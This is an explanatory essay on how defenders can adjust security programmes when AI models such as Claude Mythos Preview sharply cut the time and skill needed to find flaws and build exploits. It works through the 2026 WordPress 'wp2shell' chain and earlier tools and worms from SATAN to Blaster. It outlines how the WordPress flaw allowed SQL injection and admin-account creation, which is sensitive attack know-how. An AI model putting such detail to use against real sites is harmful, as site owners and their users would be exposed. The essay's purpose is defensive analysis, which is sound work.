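# How defenders should adjust security programmes when attacker capability takes a step change

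## What does it mean for attacker capability to jump, and for a security programme to respond?

A security programme is everything an organisation does to protect its computer systems, including its staff, rules, deadlines, tools and network layout. The programme rests on assumptions, often unwritten, about how many attackers there are, what an attack costs them and how long they need. These assumptions and the rules that follow from them are the programme's doctrine. One such assumption is that there is time to patch.

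Attackers improve every year, and security programmes adjust as they go. A step change is a sudden, large fall in the cost, time or skill an attack needs. The current dispute about step changes began in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the model can find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks on its own. Government agencies were publishing advice within the month. The *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, relayed reports that the time to find a flaw and build an attack on it had dropped from months to hours, and added that the agency had no indication of misuse so far.

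An organisation in this position can keep the design of its defences and work faster, or it can change the assumptions behind that design. Following the life of a single flaw is the easiest way to see what each choice involves.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Careful design and coding prevent many vulnerabilities. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reporting, thinks these practices are unlikely ever to prevent them all, so organisations have to plan for those that remain.

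In July 2026 a security flaw came to light in WordPress, the software behind about a third of the web. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, had found it by setting the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for a way in. According to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), the search took roughly ten hours and cost about $25 in computing. That figure leaves out Kues's time, and Searchlight has a commercial interest in publicising it because the company sells early warning of such flaws.

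Kues's chain of two flaws, soon nicknamed wp2shell, lets an attacker take over a WordPress site without a password. WordPress accepts several requests bundled into one, checks them in one pass and runs them in another. A malformed request misaligns the check results with the requests, so one request runs under another's permission check. The attacker can then insert their own commands into a database query (an SQL injection) and create an administrator account.

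The next step was disclosure, which began when Kues privately reported the chain to the WordPress security team. Before the flaw became public, the team warned hosting companies and the networks that carry web traffic, which began to filter out the attack. The public learned of the flaw on Friday 17 July, when WordPress (2026) released version 7.0.2 as a patch, or corrected version, along with matching patches for two older branches. From that day wp2shell was a known vulnerability, one that has already been disclosed, usually with a fix that many users have not yet installed.

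A patch also reveals the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work backwards to an exploit, a working method or program that turns a vulnerability into access or damage. Patchstack, a company that monitors WordPress sites, saw the first attempts about 90 minutes after the release, according to *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) from UT Austin's RSOC, a security centre that serves Texas universities and agencies. Wordfence has its own sensors, and its *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) puts the first probes at 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear injection attempt thirteen minutes later, though it notes that some of the early traffic may have come from researchers. By 19 July there were reports of mass attacks.

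The time to exploit is the interval from disclosure to the first observed attack. For wp2shell it was hours. It can also be negative. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, reported that the company's decoy servers caught an attempt to exploit a flaw in the programming language PHP on 17 October 2026, four days before public disclosure and, by a later account, about twelve hours before there was a fix. That makes the flaw a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that attackers use before its maker has published a fix. Searchlight also calls wp2shell a zero-day, but companies often use the term more loosely, for any flaw that was new to the maker. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* lists "fix deployed", "exploit public" and "attacks observed" as separate events, which is sensible because their order can vary.

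### Installing the patch

The people who run the software are responsible for the last stage. The US standards body NIST, in its *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), defines patch management as identifying, prioritising, acquiring, installing and verifying patches throughout an organisation. People often skip the verification. WordPress forced its update onto affected sites automatically, but such updates can fail without anyone noticing. Falcon Internet, citing a tracking dashboard, said that about 18 percent of evaluated sites on affected versions still lacked the patch in mid-August.

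A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The security company watchTowr counted more than 100 backdoor administrator accounts on its decoy sites alone, according to UT Austin RSOC, which advises site owners to look for such accounts whether or not they have patched.

Filtering, as well as patching, did much to protect sites in those first days. Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress, wrote in *Important Security Update* (2026), on his site ma.tt, that hosts and networks had protected the vast majority of sites this way before the updates went out. He may have been a little too optimistic. Patchstack found that attackers could get round nearly every firewall rule that vendors published in the first hours, because the rules checked for the attack in the web address and WordPress also accepts it in the body of the request.

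A wholesaler with a WordPress shop might require staff to install every patch within 30 days, which in this case means by 16 August. Mass attacks began on 19 July, so the company could follow its own rule and still leave the shop exposed to them for four weeks. US federal agencies had only three days from 21 July to fix the first of the two flaws, but even that deadline fell five days after the mass attacks began.

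### What the company can change

Patching is one part of a security programme. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests questions for senior leaders to put to their security teams, and these give a fair inventory of the other parts. Does the organisation have a process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and could it cope with patching more often? What assurance does it have from suppliers? Can it detect and contain suspicious activity? What plans does it have for an incident, and how did the last rehearsal go? The list also covers the controls on critical systems and whether more resources would help.

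A company can change all this at three levels.

*Settings* are deadlines and staffing. The wholesaler could cut its patching deadline from 30 days to three for internet-facing systems, and pay somebody to be on call at weekends, since the WordPress patch came out on a Friday. Neither change alters the network or the list of tools.

*Priorities* determine which defences get funded. The wholesaler might drop its annual outside audit and spend the money on a service that watches its servers day and night. It would still have the same kinds of defence, but in different proportions.

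*Design* is the architecture and the assumptions behind it. The shop's server is currently on the same network as payroll and the order book, which is tolerable if staff will always patch the server before anyone breaks in. If the company instead assumes that someone will eventually break in first, it moves the shop to a separate network segment from which an intruder can reach nothing else of value. Measures that limit an intruder's reach in this way are called containment.

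The levels differ in how hard a mistake is to reverse. A manager can put a deadline back to 30 days next quarter, whereas a rebuilt network stays in place for years. A change at one level can also require a change at another. A three-day limit is hard to keep without automatic installation, which means giving up some of the testing and approval that the company used to require. Even so, a shorter deadline still assumes that the patch can arrive before the attacker. Souppaya and Scarfone's NIST guide describes patching as preventive maintenance and a cost of doing business, which is a natural view as long as the maintainer controls the schedule.

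### Four kinds of jump

"Attackers have become more capable" can mean at least four things.

One kind of jump makes **known attacks easier to use**. The standard example is Metasploit, a toolkit from 2003 that packaged ready-made exploits for anyone to run. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an essay for the investment firm a16z, point out that somebody still had to write each exploit, choose a target and run the attack. A defender facing this kind of jump can find out which flaws have a packaged exploit and patch those first. The response mostly involves changing settings and sticking to that order.

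**Faster exploit writing** undermines that ordering. Ezra and Zhang cite a 2017 RAND study of more than 200 zero-days, in which a professional needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. They also cite an estimate that attackers have used only about six percent of published vulnerabilities, and one researcher's view that most of the gap exists because attackers lacked the time to exploit the rest. If so, companies that patched the few dangerous flaws and let the others wait were relying on attackers being short of time. Once exploits take hours to write, a flaw may be unattacked only because nobody has got round to it. Defenders then need to patch a wider range of flaws more quickly, or use a temporary protection, such as a filter in front of the server, until they install the patch.

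Where AI leads to **more flaws being found**, the right response depends on who finds them. When software makers find them first, they release many more patches, which defenders need enough labour to sort and test. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) counts roughly 1,093 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly release for November 2026, the second month running above a thousand. When attackers find the flaws first, there is no patch to install. Earlier in 2026, Searchlight's researchers used AI to uncover a set of flaws in cPanel, a widely used control panel for web hosting, and attackers had already been exploiting one of them for two months. No patching deadline, however short, would have helped during those months, but exposing fewer systems to the internet would have, as would containment. Center for Internet Security's *Mythos AI* notes that zero-days are not new, though their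 scale might be.

The fourth kind is **less skill needed**, which changes who attacks and whom they target. Joint guidance from the cyber agencies of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as reported by SecurityBrief UK, says that AI lowers the barrier for less skilled attackers and gives capable ones more speed and scale. Ezra and Zhang add that small organisations have always faced mass attacks but escaped hands-on ones, because they were not worth days of a skilled attacker's time. A small firm that has relied on not being worth targeting may have to revise its threat model before changing any deadlines. It may also have to ask which of its protections only make an attack tedious and which block it outright.

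A single tool can bring several of these changes at once, and it is easy to misread which ones it has brought. The wp2shell case is good evidence of cheap discovery and fast exploit writing, but weak evidence that skill no longer matters. Kues is an expert who chose the target, steered the model and checked its output, and he describes those as skills that AI still handles badly.

### Two positions

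The first position is that defenders should keep their security architecture and work faster. A SecurityWeek article says that best practice "fundamentally remains the same" but the pace changes, and it expects the attacker's advantage to grow dramatically. People who hold this view argue that most organisations have never fully followed existing advice on patching, access control, logging and limiting exposure, and that an attacker with an AI model still has to get past those measures where they exist. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that fundamentals remain the investment with the highest return, and notes that the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview succeeded against weakly defended systems with no active defenders. (Tests of stronger models on harder networks could invalidate that last reason.) On this view, a redesign in the middle of an emergency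 takes money and attention away from work that is known to be effective.

The second position is that defenders should change their doctrine. Moses, whom Ezra and Zhang quote, argues that a patching deadline of a week or a month assumes a pause before the first attacks, and that this pause has gone. If attackers can strike before a patch is in place, extra effort will not fix a programme that depends on patching first. Coker (2026), in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, reports the advice of Symantec's Dick O'Brien to move beyond patching and assume exploitation. The World Economic Forum (2026) wants organisations to abolish fixed patch cycles and calls an architecture built around containment essential. ISACA's *AI Has Squeezed the Vulnerability Exploitation Clock* (2026), from the professional body for IT auditors, recommends revising threat models and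 replacing piecemeal patching with systemic fixes. Organisations would still patch, but their overall security would no longer depend on patching in time.

Many proposals combine changes to settings with changes to design. In one advisory, CSA Singapore asks for shorter patch cycles, which are a setting, and for segmented networks and an "assume breach" mentality, which are design. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) tells organisations to strengthen fundamentals and patch promptly, but also says the threat will require "a rethink of process" and recommends architectures that assume breach. New Zealand's NCSC asks leaders whether their vulnerability programme needs to change, and also holds that effective controls remain the best line of defence.

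Part of the overlap arises because organisations start from different places. Network segmentation is old advice. A bank that segmented its network ten years ago can follow the Singaporean list almost entirely by working faster, while the wholesaler with its shop and payroll on one network would have to rebuild that network.

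## What changed after earlier attack tools were published?

Programmers were publishing tools that made attacks easier long before Mythos Preview, so some record exists of how defenders responded, but it is patchy. Browser makers have counted encrypted page loads for over a decade, but the evidence for the oldest tools is mostly advisories and mailing-list posts, at least one of them by the maker of a rival product.

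### SATAN (1995)

On 5 April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released a free scanner, SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks). The user enters the name of a machine or a whole domain and picks a light, normal or heavy scan. The program then lists the weaknesses it finds on each machine, with instructions for fixing them, but does not break in.

SATAN put knowledge of existing flaws in one place and automated the search for them. John Fisher of CIAC, the US Department of Energy's incident team, pointed out in *A Look at SATAN* (1995) that a free scanner called ISS had been around for several years, though it had no proper interface and checked for fewer things. Brown reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (1995) that all the flaws on SATAN's list were already public, but that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look them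 up.

Many people expected trouble from SATAN's release. Brown reported that one industry newspaper had compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Fisher thought a large impact was guaranteed, and that a system's safety would depend on who ran SATAN against it first. Two days before the release, the centre now known as CERT/CC issued an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995). In a later revision, it said people would probably use the tool to pick targets. Venema and Farmer conceded that SATAN was a "two-edged sword", but said intruders already had more capable tools.

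Defenders mostly did what SATAN's documentation recommended. Silicon Graphics issued a list of patches for the relevant holes on the day SATAN came out, and CIAC (1995) passed the list on. IBM wrote up eleven weaknesses that SATAN probed in its AIX operating system. Fisher's colleagues wrote Courtney, a program that raised an alarm when someone ran a SATAN scan. Patching and reconfiguring were already part of administrators' jobs, and Courtney added some monitoring. The advice to put a firewall around the worst machines went further because it changed the layout of the network.

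Two days after SATAN's release, Christopher Klaus declared the danger over. In *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, Klaus (1995) joked that the internet had survived the hordes and argued that SATAN was a poor tool for intruders. It needed a web browser, the Perl programming language and 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time, so an administrator would probably notice it. In the same message, Klaus announced a new version of ISS, a scanner he had written himself. By September, CERT (1995) was reporting that intruders were scanning large parts of the internet with ISS and had completely compromised many systems as a result. The CERT summary did not mention SATAN.

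The July summary does not mention SATAN either. In it, CERT (1995) described a large increase in attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, and said that programs to automate them had become widespread. SATAN checked for NFS weaknesses, so some intruders may have used it to find their targets, but the summaries do not establish this, and the attack programs were separate tools.

In December 1996 Farmer published a survey of 1,734 prominent internet hosts belonging to banks, credit unions, newspapers, US federal agencies and sex sites. He scanned them using SATAN with some extra tests. Farmer (1996, *Conclusions and Recommendations*) reported that about 65 percent had significant weaknesses, and 31 percent had a known hole that an intruder could usually exploit by typing a few commands. For 469 randomly chosen hosts, the figures were 33 and 17 percent. Farmer called all of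 these upper limits because he did not break in to confirm them. Without a comparable count from before SATAN, the figures cannot show whether the tool had made security better or worse.

Twenty months after a very public warning, a large share of prominent sites still had holes with well-known fixes. Few sites were watching for scans, either. Farmer's *Testing methodology* notes that anyone running Courtney or a similar detector would have seen suspicious activity, yet he received only three e-mails in response to his scan of some 2,200 hosts.

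### Metasploit (2003)

SATAN identified vulnerabilities, and Metasploit, by H. D. Moore, let users exploit them. Metasploit separates the exploit from the payload, the code that runs once the exploit has succeeded, so the user can pick one of each and combine them. Because people could now run both without being able to write either, the obvious fear was a wave of attacks by unskilled people.

Security testers also adopted Metasploit, which gave defenders a cheap way to check whether a hole in their own network was exploitable. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009. Patch teams learned to treat a ready-made Metasploit exploit as a reason to fix a flaw first, and EPSS, a public scoring system that estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw, includes the existence of such an exploit among its inputs. Defenders changed the order in which they patched flaws and moved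 some money into testing, but they kept the same architecture.

It is hard to establish how much Metasploit itself added to the number of attacks. The best-known related study is about disclosure in general. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at Symantec's research laboratory, used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. After disclosure, attacks on those flaws multiplied, by about 100,000 times in the most extreme case. But the study does not isolate the effect of exploit code, because disclosure usually brings publicity, technical detail, a patch that attackers can reverse-engineer and sometimes exploit code, all within a few days. Simply comparing flaws with and without a Metasploit exploit would not isolate it either, because people write exploits for flaws that would attract attackers anyway.

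### Firesheep (2010) and encryption by default

Firesheep is a better test of whether a tool can force a redesign, because it exploited a flawed design decision that many large websites had made.

When a user logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser then sends with every request in place of the password. In 2010 many sites encrypted only the login page, so anyone nearby on an open Wi-Fi network could read the cookie and use it. Eric Butler's Firefox extension, Firesheep, did this automatically. Its user pressed a button, waited for names and photographs to appear in a sidebar, and double-clicked on one to be logged in as that person (codebutler, *Firesheep*, 2010). Fratto objected to the release in *Releasing Firesheep* (2010). He had downloaded and installed the tool in three minutes, then taken over his wife's Facebook session.

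Tools before Firesheep had exploited the same weakness, according to eWeek's *New Twitter Session Hijacking Tool Follows Firesheep*, which reported 339,000 Firesheep downloads within days. By December there had been 919,997, and Butler and Gallagher (2010) complained in *Firesheep* that people had drawn the wrong lesson. News articles warned against open Wi-Fi, someone released an add-on to detect Firesheep, and antivirus companies began to target it, but none of this changed the websites. Butler held that the only effective fix was to use HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, for the whole visit. HTTPS had existed since 1994.

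In January 2011, three months after the attack tool Firesheep was published, Facebook began offering HTTPS for its whole site. It had previously used HTTPS only on pages that asked for a password. *Building More Secure Applications for Users* (Rice, 2011) presented the option as protection on public networks, and users had to switch it on.

About 35 percent of Facebook users turned on secure web pages themselves. The rest stayed exposed until Facebook made secure pages the default. It did this first in North America, as Dark Reading's *Facebook Adopts Secure Web Pages By Default* reported, and everywhere by July 2013.

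Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) describes what the change involved. Setting up an encrypted connection takes up to two extra round trips between browser and server. That added about 40 milliseconds for a user in Vancouver and could add 600 for one in Jakarta, so Facebook built servers closer to its users. It also changed how its cookies worked and gave outside developers 150 days to move their applications to HTTPS. Some phones could not handle encryption and needed an exception. The redesign took 33 months from Firesheep's release.

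The rest of the web took longer to adopt encryption. In 2015, five years after Firesheep, between 55 and 70 percent of page loads were still unencrypted, according to *Let's Encrypt* by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that proves its identity. The five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year for the simplest kind, and installing one often took an administrator more than an hour. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing free certificates automatically in December 2015 and had issued 538 million by January 2019.

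*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 to 45 percent of page visits in Google's Chrome browser were encrypted in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent around 2020, after which the share levelled off. On 21 October 2026, sixteen years after Firesheep, Google's engineers announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection to a public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

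Firesheep probably led Facebook to adopt HTTPS sooner, but it explains little of the rise in HTTPS use after 2015. Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, trace the wider campaign to public reports of surveillance and tampering with web traffic. They also list pressure from browsers, search rankings and a US government mandate. Let's Encrypt launched during the same period, so its separate effect is also uncertain, though it removed the cost of buying a certificate, which public alarm had not done.

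### Mimikatz (2011) and isolated credentials

Windows keeps the credentials of logged-on users in memory so that they do not have to retype a password each time they open a shared folder. In 2011, one Windows component still kept the password itself in a form that the system could decrypt. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine could decrypt it too, and Mimikatz, a tool by the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, let them do it with a couple of commands.

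If a technician had logged on to an office PC to repair it, an intruder on that PC could collect the technician's password and use it on the servers. Attackers already knew how to reuse stolen Windows credentials, and researchers had described one method in 1997, but Mimikatz made it easy to move from one machine to many. Delpy, who wrote Mimikatz, has said that he warned Microsoft, and that the company did not consider it a real vulnerability because the attacker needed administrator rights first. That reasoning was fair for a single PC, but on an office network where the same technician logs on to everything, an attacker with administrator rights on one PC could gain access to the other machines.

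Microsoft first responded with advice and changes to settings. In 2012 it told customers to keep powerful accounts off ordinary machines, which for many companies meant reorganising how their administrators worked. Windows 8.1, released in 2013, stopped storing readable passwords by default, and a 2014 update let older versions do the same. But an intruder with administrator rights could turn password storage back on and wait for the next logon.

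Credential Guard, which came with Windows 10 in 2015, changed how Windows stores certain credentials. It keeps them in a small environment that the processor's virtualisation features separate from the rest of Windows, so that even an administrator cannot read them out of memory. Microsoft turned it on by default for eligible business machines in 2022, eleven years after Mimikatz. However, an intruder can still record keystrokes, and Credential Guard does not cover local accounts or the central password database on a company's domain controllers. Its effect is harder to measure than that of HTTPS because nobody can count the thefts it prevented.

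### Fuzzing (AFL and OSS-Fuzz)

A fuzzer feeds a program many malformed inputs and watches for crashes, some of which are caused by vulnerabilities. The technique dates from the late 1980s. AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made it much more productive by keeping any input that reached a new part of the code and mutating it further. Google's OSS-Fuzz has run such fuzzers continuously on open-source projects since 2016 and reports the results privately to the maintainers. By Google's count, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023.

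When fuzzers were first published, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, but fuzzing also became a routine part of defence. Software makers changed their security programmes most, moving effort and computing time into testing. For companies that only used the software, fuzzing meant more patches to install.

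### Did the fundamentals hold?

The panic over SATAN in 1995 passed, but that is weak evidence for keeping the existing architecture and relying on patching and careful configuration to absorb a better attack tool today. Farmer's survey found that many prominent sites did not have these fundamentals in place. A likelier reason for the calm is that there was little to steal. Garfinkel (1996), in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, noted that none of the vulnerable websites held truly sensitive information. Farmer thought that intruders had so far been "generally benign", and feared that this would end once money moved onto public networks.

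A competing interpretation is that where a tool exposed a design flaw, only redesign ended the problem. The Firesheep case supports this well. Most Facebook users remained exposed despite warnings, detectors and an optional setting, until encryption became the default. The Mimikatz case supports it in part, since isolation protected the credentials it covered but left intruders other ways to steal passwords. The SATAN case includes a smaller example. NFS checked so weakly who was requesting a file that Fisher, after recommending the patches, advised administrators to find a different implementation with proper authentication.

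These tools differ in whether they still work on a fully patched machine with sensible settings. SATAN and Metasploit were mostly of little use against such a machine. Firesheep and Mimikatz worked regardless, so a shorter patching deadline would have made no difference to either.

These few cases, all famous, do not show that redesign is a quick answer. The exposed organisations also did not carry out most of the redesign themselves. An employer whose staff used Facebook in cafés could not add encryption to Facebook. While it waited for Facebook to do so, it could pay for a virtual private network, which encrypts traffic as far as the employer's own servers. A company facing Mimikatz could do more, by keeping its administrators' accounts off ordinary PCs, but the isolation had to come from Microsoft. In both cases defenders needed interim protection for years.

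### Will AI bug-finding follow fuzzing?

AI bug-finding falls partly on each side of that line. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview gained full control over the execution of ten fully patched programs, so being up to date was not enough. But most of the bugs it finds are ordinary ones that a patch can remove. Fuzzing is the closest precedent, and the one Anthropic relies on. Carlini and colleagues argue that security tools have helped defenders more than attackers, and that language models will "eventually" do so too, because developers will use them to fix bugs before new code ships. They expect that the transition may be tumultuous, and that attackers could have the advantage during it if AI companies release models carelessly.

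Bug-finding tools can help defenders more than attackers because a developer can run them on code that nobody else has seen, and one fix removes a bug for every attacker at once. AI may help defenders more than fuzzers did, since a model can propose a repair, while a fuzzer only reports a crash. Anthropic also gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview first, whereas the fuzzer AFL was available to everyone from the start.

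The analogy with fuzzing is weakest on exploits, because for most of fuzzing's history an expert had to turn a fuzzer's crash report into a working attack by hand. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, and it produced working exploits 181 times. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had one by morning. If finding a flaw and weaponising it become a single step, defenders lose time they had in the years of AFL.

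Repair is the other difficulty. When Anthropic published these results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than one percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. That figure comes from the first weeks of the work and partly reflects Anthropic's decision to have people check reports before sending them, so maintainers may still catch up, but it shows that discovery can far outpace repair. OSS-Fuzz faced a version of this problem, but a model that finds thousands of serious flaws in a month makes it much larger. Users also benefit only when somebody installs the fix, which may never happen on an old device whose maker has stopped supporting it.

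Fuzzing did not find every bug. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in the video library FFmpeg since 2010, even though FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Anthropic doubts that an attacker could easily turn the flaw into a working exploit, so it matters mainly because it survived so long. Fuzzers are also best at finding flaws that make a program crash. The WordPress flaw of July 2026 was a mismatch between requests and permission checks, and a program can make that kind of mistake while appearing to run normally. AI extends the search to such errors for both attackers and defenders, and years of fuzzing are little guide to how many remain.

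The historical premise that most security tools have favoured defenders is also open to some doubt. Anthropic, which sells the models in question, offers no measurement to support it. Fuzzing fits the premise, and Metasploit may, but Mimikatz is hard to count as a defender's tool, even though it pushed Microsoft towards a better design. The prediction seems reasonable for new code from well-staffed developers. It is much less certain for software already in use, and Carlini and colleagues do not say how many years "eventually" might be.

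## What changed after earlier mass outbreaks and intrusions?

SATAN and Firesheep were published as warnings, whereas in the cases below defenders changed their security programmes after attacks had caused harm. The evidence on these cases is also better, because auditors and network researchers studied several of the attacks in detail.

A rough test of whether faster patching would have been enough is how long defenders had between the fix and the attack.

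| Attack | Fix released | Attack began | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 3 November 1988 | 2 November 1988 | None |
| Code Red, second version | 26 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 23 days |
| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | Six months |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days |
| Aurora | 21 January 2010 | December 2009 or earlier | None |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days |
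| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 days |
| SolarWinds | December 2020 | March 2020 | None |

Defenders had at least three weeks to patch in five of the eight cases, which suggests they should have worked faster. But a patch may close only one of the routes an attacker uses, as NotPetya's victims found.

### The Morris worm (1988)

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It clogged computers at most of the major US research centres. Newspapers reported 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, that number apparently came from applying MIT's estimate for its own machines to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked around estimated that 1,000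 to 3,000 machines were infected.

The worm spread in four ways. It exploited flaws in two common Unix programs, one of which handled mail. It also guessed weak passwords and abused "trusted hosts", a feature that let users of one computer into another without a password.

University programmers did most of the repair work. Berkeley, which wrote the affected version of Unix, had posted patches for both flaws by late on 3 November, and most sites were clean a day later. Commercial suppliers were slower, and several had still not provided patches after a month. One told GAO that a single fix required about twelve different patches, and that sending one to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Many sites had also disconnected from the internet, which kept the worm out but made it harder to get the fix.

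Within two weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which later issued the advisory on SATAN. It had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call. It could recommend a fix but had no authority to make anyone install it.

Faster patching could not have stopped the first wave, because no patch existed yet, but it would have helped soon afterwards. In November and December intruders broke into several sites through a different Unix flaw, which Berkeley had sent out a patch for in October. The research organisation Mitre had patched many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had patched its Berkeley machines and was waiting for another supplier to fix the rest. GAO described the problem as a race between intruders and system managers, which would also describe the WordPress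 case of 2026.

CERT improved defenders' chances in that race. It did not address trusted hosts, which were a design decision. Their main replacement, the encrypted login program SSH, appeared in 1995, after someone stole passwords from the network of its author's university in Helsinki.

### The Windows worms and Microsoft (2001–2004)

In June 2001 the security company eEye published details of a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the Code Red worm appeared on 12 July but spread slowly, because every copy worked through the same list of addresses. A week later somebody released a version that fixed this. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours.

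They then probed 10,000 of the infected machines every day from 24 July to 28 August to see whether the owners had installed the patch. In the last week of July, the patched share grew by only about 1.5 percent a day, despite heavy news coverage of the worm and experts' predictions that it would start again on 1 August. The share jumped from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm did start again.

Some owners may not have patched because they did not know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning and fell when people went home, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many were office desktops running a web server that Windows had turned on by default. A shorter patching deadline does not help when nobody knows the server exists. Microsoft did not set a good example either, as its own networks had the most infected machines.

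A second worm, Nimda, followed in September. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the two worms led some customers to rethink their use of IIS. Microsoft had already begun training developers and looking for bugs in its new .NET software when Bill Gates sent all staff his Trustworthy Computing memo on 15 January 2002.

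In his memo, Gates praised his teams for producing fixes quickly but said this was not enough. He wanted designs that produced far fewer flaws, fixes that reached customers automatically, and priority for security whenever it conflicted with a new feature. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full, with some mockery because Gates's example of good practice was a change to Outlook that Microsoft had taken years to make. An analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) complained that Microsoft had always patched the affected product without changing the architecture that let attackers in.

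The memo did not make existing software safe. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software and infected at least 75,000 machines. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre near Seattle. A patch had been available since the previous July, and *Slammer* (Panko, 2003) notes that Microsoft had labelled it critical. Again, many people did not know they were running the software, because it came bundled inside other products.

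Anyone who had patched at a leisurely pace over the autumn was safe from Slammer, but once the worm was out, no human could react fast enough to stop it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Many network operators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, but it had infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines in the first ten minutes. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), by the same researchers, concluded that defenders would have to automate their response. It also warned that rarely used software was no longer safe, because a worm this fast could find 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour.

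The Blaster worm appeared in August 2003, 26 days after the release of a patch for the flaw it exploited, and infected at least 100,000 Windows machines. *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005) reports that the worm was still active two years later, despite Microsoft's removal tool and another worm written to remove it.

In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing its patches once a month, on what became known as Patch Tuesday. Until then it had released each patch when it was ready, so administrators could not plan for them. According to Microsoft's *10 years of Update Tuesdays* (2013), customers' top request concerned the timing of patches. Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023) adds that irregular releases had made it hard for companies to install critical patches promptly.

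This was a change to settings, and it partly slowed things down, because a finished fix could now wait weeks for its release date. The delay is reasonable if a predictable schedule leads more people to install the patch and few attackers find the flaw in the meantime. But the schedule also led nearly every IT department to plan on having time to patch, an assumption that Moses and others now challenge.

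Microsoft released the redesign in August 2004 as Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. It turned on XP's built-in firewall, which Microsoft had previously shipped switched off. The firewall blocks incoming connections that the user's machine did not initiate, so a worm like Blaster cannot reach the flawed service even on an unpatched machine. The service pack also pushed users towards automatic updates.

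Analysts disagreed about how much of Service Pack 2 was due to the worms. John Pescatore said in CRN's *Happy Anniversary MSBlast* that much of it could be traced directly to Blaster, while others denied a direct link. Some evidence suggests that Service Pack 2 worked. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, a Microsoft manager reported few detections of Blaster or its successor, Sasser, on machines with Service Pack 2, and credited the firewall. But those machines also had the patches for both worms, so the low count cannot show how much the firewall contributed.

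Some evidence also supports working faster. Microsoft said in eWeek's *Sasser* that recovery had taken 38 days after Blaster but only five after Sasser, which struck in the spring of 2004. Service Pack 2 was not out yet, so the improvement cannot have come from the new default. Microsoft attributed it to having a response process ready in advance, though that process did not prevent the outbreak.

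Careful customers bought firewalls and turned off services they did not need, but only Microsoft could change the default settings on hundreds of millions of PCs. When it did so in Service Pack 2, the update broke some existing programs, and Microsoft let companies block its automatic delivery until April 2005 while they tested it.

### Aurora and BeyondCorp (2010)

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that intruders operating from China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. It had detected them in mid-December and said at least twenty other large companies had been targets. The campaign became known as Aurora.

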